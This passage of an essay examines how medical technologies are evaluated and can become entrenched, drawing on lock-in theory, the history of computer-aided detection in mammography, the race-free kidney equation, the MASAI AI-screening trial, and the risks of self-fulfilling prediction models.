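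A randomised trial helps because both groups start with the same expectations, but it cannot correct for expectations that fell before it began. For example, participants in a chatbot trial who have never had a nurse phone them may report that they are perfectly content.

How much this matters depends on how fast values change. Van de Poel cites an estimate that cultural values take 50 to 100 years to shift, but also studies that found faster change. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, health and safety gained importance relative to privacy and economic welfare, then later lost some of that importance. The problem is probably small for most values over a one-year trial. It is more serious for a hospital that has surveyed its patients for a decade and treats rising scores as proof of improvement.

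As a precaution, testers can measure things that do not depend on expectations, such as how many infections the follow-up system missed. They can also have a new group of patients rate the same recorded conversations every few years. If the ratings go up, the patients' standards have probably gone down.

People may also misjudge each other's values. Van de Poel describes *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people follow a norm that most of them privately dislike because each believes the others support it. Patients who dislike a chatbot might accept it without complaint because they assume everyone else is happy with it. Their values would not have changed, and an anonymous survey could reveal this by asking both what they want and what they think others want.

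### Is whatever people come to accept acceptable?

Some people might draw a relativist conclusion. If technology helps form the values by which each generation judges it, perhaps no generation's judgment is better than another's, and care in 2040 is good if patients at the time accept it.

A change in people's values does not establish relativism, because whether the change is an improvement is a separate question. Danaher and Sætra say that they are describing changes in what people believe to be right, and that moral truth could stay the same throughout. Van de Poel distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability, and says that a given change may be progress, regress, morally neutral or too uncertain to judge. The relativist also has trouble explaining what was wrong with past practices that most people accepted at the time.

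Anyone who rejects relativism still needs a standard, and current opinion alone cannot provide it. Moral realists hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, neglect remains unacceptable even if patients no longer notice or mind that nobody listens to them. This gives critics a basis for objecting to low standards, but realists have difficulty explaining how anyone comes to know these moral facts, especially if technology influences moral judgement.

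Other philosophers base values on what people desire, usually corrected in some way, for example to what they would want if fully informed. Van de Poel discusses a version by Graham Oddie in which people adjust their desires out of concern for one another until they all want the same things. This can go badly wrong if one of them is an egoist, because everyone else may end up wanting what the egoist wants. In much the same way, patients who don't want to be a burden could reach agreement with a hospital that wants cheap follow-up.

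Van de Poel and Kudina reply with a quotation from the pragmatist John Dewey: "The fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability". Dewey treated moral principles as hypotheses, and they treat values the same way. When a technology creates a situation that feels wrong, people investigate, and they may reinterpret an old value or develop a new one. Whether the revised value resolves the problem depends largely on conditions outside people's minds, so some revisions are better than others.

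Pragmatism explains the Glass debate well but accounts less easily for Wagner's worry, because pragmatist inquiry starts from unease, and patients who have come to expect less may feel none. A pragmatist can reply that a lasting solution has to work for everyone it affects, including the patient whose complication the chatbot missed. This is a good reply as long as someone is still looking for such patients.

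More specific standards are also available. *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (van de Poel, 2022) discusses Elizabeth O'Neill's proposal to check whether a technology disrupts established norms that serve people's shared ends. Van de Poel finds this useful but too conservative, since an old norm may have survived because it suits the powerful, and new problems such as climate change may require new norms. As an alternative, van de Poel mentions asking whether a technology supports important human capabilities, as some value-sensitive designers already do. Kruizinga and colleagues propose human dignity and self-consistency, which they take from Albert Camus, as guides for revising other principles. People could dispute any of these standards, but a hospital cannot meet them merely by lowering its patients' expectations.

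Van de Poel's own suggestion is probably the most practical, and it does not require settling the dispute between realists and their critics first. It treats value change as a change in *justified* beliefs about what is valuable, so it requires examining why people changed their minds. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* gives the example of a 1960s host who might have offered guests a cigarette out of care for them, whereas today the same care would usually rule it out. People had learned what smoking does to the body, which is a good reason to revise what care requires. Patients also have a good reason to stop expecting a nurse's call if they have tried both and found that the chatbot catches problems sooner, but not if they stop only because the hospital no longer offers one, since that teaches them nothing about which is better.

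## Can early adoption trap medicine in a poor technology?

A hospital that replaces its nurses' follow-up calls with a chatbot may also let go of the nurses who made them. If patients later ask for the calls back, the hospital has to hire and train people again. This is a small-scale example of the control horn of Collingridge's dilemma, though his own cases were mostly huge projects such as nuclear power stations. Economists have studied a less obvious way for a technology to become hard to replace, in which many buyers each make a small, sensible choice and together end up with a technology that may be worse than the alternative.

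### The typewriter keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the keyboard to explain path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental events shape the outcome. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 machines with the QWERTY layout. Rival machines without typebars soon appeared, and some had a more sensible "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

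David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Offices then wanted the machine most typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, a mutual dependence David calls technical interrelatedness. Economies of scale also made a layout cheaper to use as more people adopted it. Finally, the investment was hard to reverse because typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

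### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur modeled this kind of story mathematically, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half the buyers, called type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it.

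Let *n*(A) and *n*(B) be the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology. A buyer of type R then gets:

- *a* + *r* × *n*(A) from technology A
- *b* + *r* × *n*(B) from technology B

Here *a* is larger than *b* because R buyers like A better to begin with, and *r* is the amount by which each extra adopter improves a technology. An R buyer will choose B when the second line exceeds the first, which happens when *n*(B) − *n*(A) is greater than (*a* − *b*) / *r*. If *a* is 12, *b* is 10 and *r* is 0.1, that threshold is 2 / 0.1, or 20 adopters. Once B leads by more than 20, R buyers choose it too. S buyers were already choosing B, so every buyer now picks it and its lead can only grow.

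Before that point, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. If S buyers are equally attached to B, either technology can win, and one gets far enough ahead after about 440 buyers on average. If S buyers prefer B by only 1 instead of 2, A needs a lead of just over 10 to win them over, and it will win about two times in three. Even someone who knows every buyer's preferences can calculate only the odds, because the result depends on which buyers happen to arrive early.

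The model also shows why delay makes correction more expensive. When B leads by 30, an R buyer gets 1 more from B than from A, so a subsidy slightly above 1 would make A the better choice for that buyer again. When B leads by 100, the subsidy has to be above 8. A modest tax or grant that would have changed the outcome early has no effect later. In Croy's terms, the middle period in which people can still act ends at a definite point, although nobody in the market may notice it.

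Arthur's argument for lock-in depends heavily on the assumption that each new adopter keeps adding value. Arthur points out that if the improvements run out, the two technologies may share the market. If a technology instead becomes less attractive as more people use it, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, an early lead tends to correct itself. The model also assumes that buyers cannot wait and that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices.

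### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the argument for lock-in depends mostly on those last assumptions. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three claims that people make when they say history has trapped them. In the mildest, an early choice had lasting effects but did no harm, as when a country happens to choose one side of the road to drive on. In the next, the choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the strongest, which they call third-degree path dependence, people knew or could have known of a better option that was worth the cost of switching, and they still didn't take it. Only this last kind is an error that someone could have remedied, and they argue that it is rare.

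In a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 article, the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, and so chooses A. Each adoption makes A better, so all later buyers choose it too. But B would improve faster if people adopted it, and after more than 30 adoptions it would be worth more than A with the same number of adopters. Everyone ends up with the worse technology, although each person chose sensibly.

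Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the outcome depends on who knows these figures. If buyers know them and expect more than 30 others to follow, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows them, nobody has made an avoidable mistake. If only B's owner knows them, the owner can give each early buyer a discount of more than 6 and recover the money from later buyers.

Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the videocassette recorder. Sony's Betamax format had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years before VHS arrived in 1977. Early adoption did not trap buyers in Betamax. They wanted longer tapes, which VHS offered, and by mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the keyboard story, including the evidence that QWERTY is much worse than its later rival, the Dvorak layout. David had cited US Navy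 experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

The reply is strong against anyone who treats every old technology as a mistake, but it is less reassuring for medicine. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of getting everyone to switch, so an old technology counts as efficient if a switch would be too hard to organise. That is a fair standard for judging policy, but it makes remediable errors scarce partly by definition. They also dismiss as merely regrettable the cases in which nobody could have known better. Those cases are the prediction horn of Collingridge's dilemma, and the patients in them still receive worse care.

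The remaining reason is that their claim concerns private markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". American hospitals buy in a market, but governments and insurers decide much of what hospitals earn from using a product, and patients rarely choose the product. Owners can use their money to protect a poor technology as well as to promote a good one. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauges, which found that the people involved understood how early adoption would encourage further adoption and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred.

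### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening in the United States is an unusually well-documented medical case. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998. According to *Expanding Horizons* (Retson and Eghtedari, 2023), its developers had trained it on only several hundred mammograms, and it took about six minutes to analyse the four images of a standard examination.

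The early evidence came largely from laboratory studies, in which the software often marked the cancers on selected mammograms. In a clinic, however, only about five women in every thousand screened have cancer, and the radiologist must dismiss nearly all the marks. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculated that, even on the most optimistic view of CAD, the software would help find one additional cancer for every 1,000 women screened, and the radiologist would have to discount 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

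Few radiologists wanted CAD at first, and in 2001 they used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, raised what it paid for readings that used CAD. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* explains that mammography paid badly, so too few radiologists were doing it just as the government was encouraging more women to attend screening. The extra money was meant to ease the shortage. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Ridley reports in *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization* that its use in Medicare grew by 91% between 2004 and 2008, while experts were still debating whether it worked.

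### What the studies found

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 screening centres in three states. Seven of the centres introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so false alarms rose from 98 to 128 for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by nearly 20%. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to 4.20 afterwards.

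The study had weaknesses. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to rule out a useful improvement in sensitivity, which rose from 80.4% to 84.0%. The radiologists were also new to the software. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes the "firestorm of debate" that followed and reports evidence in favour of CAD from the radiologist Matthew Gromet, who found that it helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small rise in recalls. Gromet said that having two radiologists read every mammogram might help as much, but that most American practices could not afford it.

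An English randomised trial, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, gave this argument some support. Researchers assigned 31,057 women to have their mammograms read by two people, by one person with CAD, or, in most cases, both ways. Among the women whose mammograms were read both ways, two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. So CAD might have been a reasonable substitute for a second reader in England, where two readers were normal. In the United States, CAD was usually added to a single reader, and the trial did not test whether that helped.

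Lehman and colleagues came much closer to answering that question by comparing 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD against 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

All of these differences could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain them. CAD did lead to more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous, but not of invasive cancer.

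The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. Perhaps they looked less carefully at areas the software had not marked. But Lehman and colleagues advise caution, because this was a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult cases. The study is therefore only weak evidence that CAD made radiologists worse, though it is good evidence that CAD did not help much in American practice.

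By then Medicare was paying about $7 for each use of CAD, and many private insurers were paying over $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at more than $400 million a year. The software might have been worth the money if it saved time, but the study did not measure that.

### Why did it stay?

CAD remained common despite the unfavourable early studies, which suggests that evidence alone does not decide what clinics use. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) surveyed random samples of screening centres to see whether use had fallen. Among those with digital equipment, 91.4% used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Medicare stopped paying extra for mammograms read with CAD in 2018, according to UCLA Health, twenty years after the technology was approved and eleven years after Fenton's study.

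Payment is the best-supported cause of CAD's rise. Use was below 5% three years after approval and rose sharply once Medicare paid more. Payment also gave centres a reason to keep using CAD, since even at $7 per mammogram, a centre that read 10,000 a year would have lost $70,000 a year by stopping. The evidence about CAD's persistence is weaker than the evidence about its adoption, because the last of the three surveys took place before the payment ended and so cannot show whether use fell afterwards.

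New equipment probably also helped CAD spread and stay in use. Centres were replacing film with digital machines in the same years, which made CAD easier to add, and a centre that had already bought the software saved little by switching it off. Payment may therefore explain slightly less of the rise than it appears to.

Habit and lost skill seem to matter less. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD show that many could read without it when they had to. Radiologists also don't become dependent on advice they ignore. Retson and Eghtedari cite research in which radiologists found up to 88% of CAD's marks easy to dismiss, and other studies in which the marks rarely changed their minds.

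Fear of lawsuits may plausibly have influenced radiologists. One who missed a cancer might have to explain in court why they had switched the software off, or why they had overlooked a mark it made. None of these studies measured how much either worry influenced anyone.

### Was this lock-in?

For an individual screening centre, CAD fits the ordinary meaning of lock-in fairly well, since giving it up meant losing income. But it does not fit Arthur's model, in which each adopter makes the technology more valuable to the next. Radiologists gained little from other radiologists' use of CAD. Arthur's model also has chance give one technology a small early lead over an equal rival, whereas CAD had almost no users until a large buyer changed the price. A better description is that a payment rule kept a weak technology in place and was slow to change in response to evidence.

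Any centre could have stopped using CAD on its own without affecting its patients' care elsewhere, and the main obstacle was a fee that officials could change. If CAD had been like the keyboard, one centre could hardly have abandoned it while the others kept it, so somebody would have had to organise a collective switch.

CAD also looks like the remediable error that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare. By 2015 at the latest, there was strong evidence against paying extra for it, and the payment could feasibly have been stopped. The case is less clear before then, because defenders could cite studies in its favour. Fenton's team estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them with CAD, to settle its effect on sensitivity. American screening produces that many in about nine days. While few centres had the software, Medicare could have made the extra payment conditional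 on joining such a study. UCLA Health reports that Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, two doctors who study breast screening, have since recommended tying payment for new AI to better outcomes for patients.

### Removing race from the kidney equation

Medicine does sometimes abandon a technology even after nearly everyone has adopted it. Doctors judge kidney function by estimating how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories calculate this estimate from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 1999 the standard American equations also used race. The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, higher measured filtration rates than white participants with the same creatinine level.

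A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier. Suppose two women of the same age have the same creatinine level, and the equation gives the white woman an estimate of 18 and the Black woman 20.9. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below, so the white woman could start and the Black woman could not. The equation applied an average difference between groups to individuals, using race, a social and imprecise category.

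The reversal took about five years, from the first hospitals to the national rules. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the race adjustment in 2017, and medical students and doctors campaigned for other hospitals to follow. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which considered 26 options. Researchers led by Lesley Inker re-estimated the equation without race, and in September 2021 the task force recommended the new version for all laboratories. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022. It then told hospitals to identify Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-free equation and credit them with the lost time. By early 2024 more than 14,000 people had received credit, averaging about two years each, but the change came too late for patients who had died waiting.

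The new equation does not improve accuracy for everyone. In Inker's test data, the old one overestimated kidney function in Black patients by a median of 3.7 units and was nearly right for everyone else. The new one underestimates it in Black patients by 3.6 and overestimates it in others by 3.9. The errors are now similar in size, but some patients who are not Black may get treatment later than before. The task force made a judgement about fairness as well as accuracy. It also recommended wider use of a second blood test, cystatin C, which gives better estimates in combination with creatinine.

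The kidney equation was closer to Arthur's model than CAD was in one respect, because an equation is more useful when every laboratory uses the same one. Doctors can then compare a patient's results from different places, and a hospital that switched alone lost some of that ability. Yet the equation changed sooner after serious opposition began than CAD's payment did. Nobody earned a fee for using race, no company owned the equation, and the replacement needed only the same blood sample and a change to laboratory software. Two professional bodies also had enough authority to get laboratories to switch together. Cystatin C had fewer of these advantages, since it costs more to measure and many laboratories had to send samples elsewhere.

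How widely people use a technology is a poor guide to how hard it will be to remove. The difficulty seems to depend more on who loses money from the change, whether a replacement fits the existing equipment, and whether anyone has the authority to coordinate the switch.

### Where lock-in could come from now

Medical AI today has at least one parallel with CAD. Radiologists feel pressure to use and promote tools that large studies have not yet proven, Elmore and Lee wrote, according to UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit*. The newer software is much better than the CAD of 1998, and some of it has been tested in a Swedish randomised trial, the kind of test that CAD lacked. Payment may also be a smaller danger this time. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* considers further extra payments for AI in radiology highly unlikely,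 although in 2020 Medicare agreed to temporary ones for software that flags possible strokes.

Hospitals are more likely to be trapped by their dependence on the companies that sell record systems. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about two-thirds of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the supplier of their record system. Changing that supplier is expensive. Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, spent about $1.2 billion moving to Epic's record system. A supplier's own model already has access to the patient data and shows its alerts on the screens that nurses use. A competitor has to arrange both, so a hospital may keep an adequate model when a better one exists.

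The claim that this has kept worse models in use is conjecture. The Epic sepsis model is suggestive, since many organisations were still running the first version about three years after the better one came out. But Epic supplied both versions, so a rival's lack of access did not cause the delay. The organisations may have lacked the staff to train the new version on their own patients. The case also gives Liebowitz and Margolis some support, because Epic had a reason to improve a criticised product and did so.

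Contracts can make a poor product harder to recognise. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reported that some suppliers' contracts discouraged hospitals from sharing information about safety problems in their record systems. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which requires makers of certified record systems to let customers discuss matters such as security, usability and their experience with the product. The Act does not automatically cover firms that sell only AI tools. It is not established how many of those firms use clauses that discourage such discussion, or whether any clause has kept a harmful tool in use. The Michigan researchers, however, were able to publish their criticism of Epic's model.

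Lost skill is the most speculative of the three possible causes of lock-in. The Polish colonoscopy study could not show that AI caused the fall in unaided detection, or that the fall would last. If skill does decline, this could also mislead a hospital deciding whether to keep the tool. Suppose doctors at first find 85% of growths without help and 90% with AI, and some years later find only 80% without help but still 90% with AI. The tool's measured benefit has doubled from 5 to 10 percentage points, which makes switching it off look more dangerous, although the tool is no better.

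CAD offers only limited reassurance here, because radiologists ignored most of its marks. Doctors will probably rely more on a tool that deserves more trust, so this risk may grow as the software improves. It may be greatest for doctors who train with AI from the start and never learn to work without it. Regular practice without the tool would guard against this. In formal models of adoption, the ability to reverse a decision is worth some sacrifice, which here would include the growths that doctors miss on days when the AI is off.

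## Can trials before wide adoption settle what design cannot?

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms years before learning how little it helped. Researchers in Sweden tested the newer AI software early on in a large randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). MASAI shows what a good trial can establish about a medical tool and how much it leaves open.

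### The MASAI trial

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to either this standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

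The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Readers could not have caught all of them, since some tumours are invisible on the mammogram or grow quickly afterwards. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that readers could have caught 20% to 30% of interval cancers earlier.

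The detection and workload figures below come from an earlier analysis of the same women. Sánchez (2026) summarises that analysis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
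| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial. This design tests whether a new method that has some other advantage, here a large saving of radiologists' time, is unacceptably worse at the main job. Researchers decide in advance how much worse it may be. In MASAI the margin was 20%, so the plausible range for the AI group's interval cancer rate had to stay below 1.2 times the other group's rate.

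The observed ratio was 0.88, but the rates amount to only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily shift numbers that small. The plausible range for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18. The AI narrowly passed because the top of that range was below 1.20. The data are consistent with AI support preventing about a third of interval cancers, but also with it increasing them by nearly a fifth.

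Some news reports claimed more than the trial showed. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers by 12%, and The ASCO Post ran the headline *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. The researchers did observe a 12% difference, and it is still the best single estimate. But the trial tested whether AI-supported screening was much worse than double reading, and the result does not show that it was better. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) used the weaker, correct wording.

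Sensitivity rose by more than chance would readily explain, but the rise is hard to interpret because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that was roughly 6.4 out of 8 per 1,000 women, or 80%, and without it, 5 out of 6.8, or about 74%. If AI had found its extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

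So it matters what the extra cancers were. Screening found about 74 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others may be tumours that the next screening round would have caught, so the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may be *overdiagnosis*, meaning cancers that would never have troubled the woman but now lead to unnecessary treatment. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a hopeful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is some evidence of benefit, but a tumour may be small because it grows slowly.

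Later screening rounds could help decide between these explanations. If AI found cancers early, the women screened with it should have fewer cancers left to find in the next round. If it mostly found harmless ones, both groups should have similar numbers in the next round. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses published so far had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint.

### What the trial left open

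The result also depends on how Sweden reads mammograms, since the 44% saving comes mainly from dropping the second reader for most women. As with the English trial of computer-aided detection, the result is a poor guide for American clinics, which usually have only one reader. Other programmes may want to use the software differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read as usual without seeing the AI's results, and the AI could send a mammogram to the discussion meeting even if neither had flagged it. Good results for one way of using the software are only indirect evidence about another.

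Gommers and colleagues compared sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer, but not by race or ethnicity. The results therefore do not show whether the software works equally well for everyone in a country with a different population.

The trial also did not measure what happens to radiologists' skills. It compared two ways of running a screening programme while the software was working. The AI arrangement changes radiologists' practice, because they read far fewer mammograms and read them with help. The Polish colonoscopy study raised the possibility that doctors' unaided performance drops after they get used to AI. To check this in mammography, researchers would have to ask radiologists to read a set of images without the software every year or so.

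### Testing in stages

Researchers recommend working up to a trial of 100,000 women in stages, so that problems such as software crashes or scores that nobody understands are found earlier. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper on heart-rhythm drugs, lists six stages. The first uses stored data from the place where the model was built, and the second uses stored data from other places and later dates. The other four take place in working clinics.

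| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The software runs on current patients, but staff do not see its output | Accuracy in this clinic, missing data, number of alerts | How people respond to it |
| Small supervised use | A few clinicians use it under close watch | Misunderstandings, workarounds, early safety problems | Rare harms and modest benefits |
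| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients get care with the tool | The size of its effect on patients | Effects that come later or in other settings |
| Follow-up | Staff keep measuring after adoption | Changes in the patients, the software or the way people use it | What would have happened without the tool |

One British hospital study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, shows how a silent trial works. The software read chest X-rays in the ordinary workflow, but radiologists and other clinicians could not see its results. The researchers reviewed those results afterwards to choose the settings for real use.

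A silent trial in a few Thai clinics could have counted the eye photographs that Google's system would reject before any patient had to travel because of a rejection. A silent trial at Michigan could also have counted the sepsis alerts, but it could not have shown nurses muting them, because staff don't receive alerts during a silent trial.

Silent trials cost less than what follows, yet they have had less attention than the stages before and after them, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for silent trials, would like them to become mandatory. At present a hospital can call almost any background test a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how clinics oversee AI,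 confirms that no formal guidance exists. It also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor their models in routine practice or retire them, so the last stage may be the weakest.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out DECIDE-AI, a guideline for small supervised use, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They drew on 151 experts from 18 countries and compare this stage to the early phases of drug testing, when researchers look mainly at safety before they measure benefit in a large trial. Their 27 items cover safety, usefulness at small scale, preparation for a bigger trial, and *human factors*, meaning how a tool and its users affect each other's performance. However, DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting a study, and a team could complete it faithfully even if the study was badly planned.

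*New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released* says the experts disagreed about whether developers should be free to change the software during this stage. Changes make the results harder to interpret, because the last patients get a different tool from the first. But if nobody may change anything, the stage seems to have little purpose. Value-sensitive design calls for repeated investigations, though people who use the method seldom report doing them. Small supervised use is the natural time for these investigations, since designers can watch real users and a mistake affects few patients. The designers can then settle on one version before the large trial begins.

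### Why an accurate model can still do harm

The first three of the six stages mostly measure accuracy, which does not guarantee a benefit. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old, scored 92% on its own, but doctors who could consult it scored only 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not.

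That result shows that accurate predictions can fail to help patients. They can also harm patients because doctors act on them, and the harm can then make the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients. It builds a model to predict who will be alive in six months and treats only those with the best prospects.

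People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, and the model correctly predicts this. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing tumours.

| Type of tumour | Alive at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive at six months when only the slow-growing group gets it |
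|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing (100 patients) | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing (100 patients) | 40 | 20 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months. Suppose the hospital checks its model by the AUC, the measure Epic used for its sepsis model. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors the model predicted would do well, and the share of those who died the model predicted would do badly. Before the policy, both shares were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so the AUC is 0.71, and the model would seem to the hospital to have improved in use.

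Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this does not depend on the particular numbers. In their simplified setting, if a hospital used to give everyone a harmless treatment and now reserves it for patients with a good outlook, the model's AUC cannot fall. This holds however accurate the model was to begin with, and however many of the excluded patients the treatment would have helped.

A more careful hospital might also check *calibration* by comparing the predicted probabilities with what happened. This check would reveal a problem, because the model predicted a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but here that would make things worse. The retrained model would predict a 20% chance for these patients, which is now their actual chance without treatment, and withholding radiotherapy would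 look even more reasonable.

Good models can fail the same checks. Suppose a clinic that has never prescribed preventive drugs introduces a model to predict heart attacks. Without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors start treating the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall to 15. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups have become more alike, and a hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a tool that had prevented 15 heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has achieved nothing, because either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference.

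Their proofs assume two kinds of patient, one treatment, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They do not show how many tools now in clinics cause this kind of harm. But their simulations produced it without extreme assumptions, and doctors do make the kind of decision that allows it. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores partly to avoid overtreating patients they expect to do badly.

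The remedy they prefer is a trial that gives the model to a random selection of clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. In the radiotherapy example, 80 of 200 patients would be alive in one group and 100 of 200 in the other, so people could see that something was wrong without knowing the model's accuracy. This is the best argument for testing in practice, because neither better design nor closer monitoring of accuracy would reliably have revealed the problem.

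### Can trials keep up with the software?

The first women entered the MASAI trial in April 2021, and the main result, on interval cancers, appeared in January 2026. The researchers had used version 1.7 of Transpara, but a newer version, 2.1, had been available to clinics since December 2024.

How much this matters depends on how different the versions are. Larsen and colleagues ran both on 117,709 past mammograms from Norway. The new version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, giving 44.5% the highest score, compared with 45.0% for the old version. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved into the top category and 24 dropped out of it, so individual results changed more than the totals suggest. The new version also gave its highest score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled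 unnecessarily.

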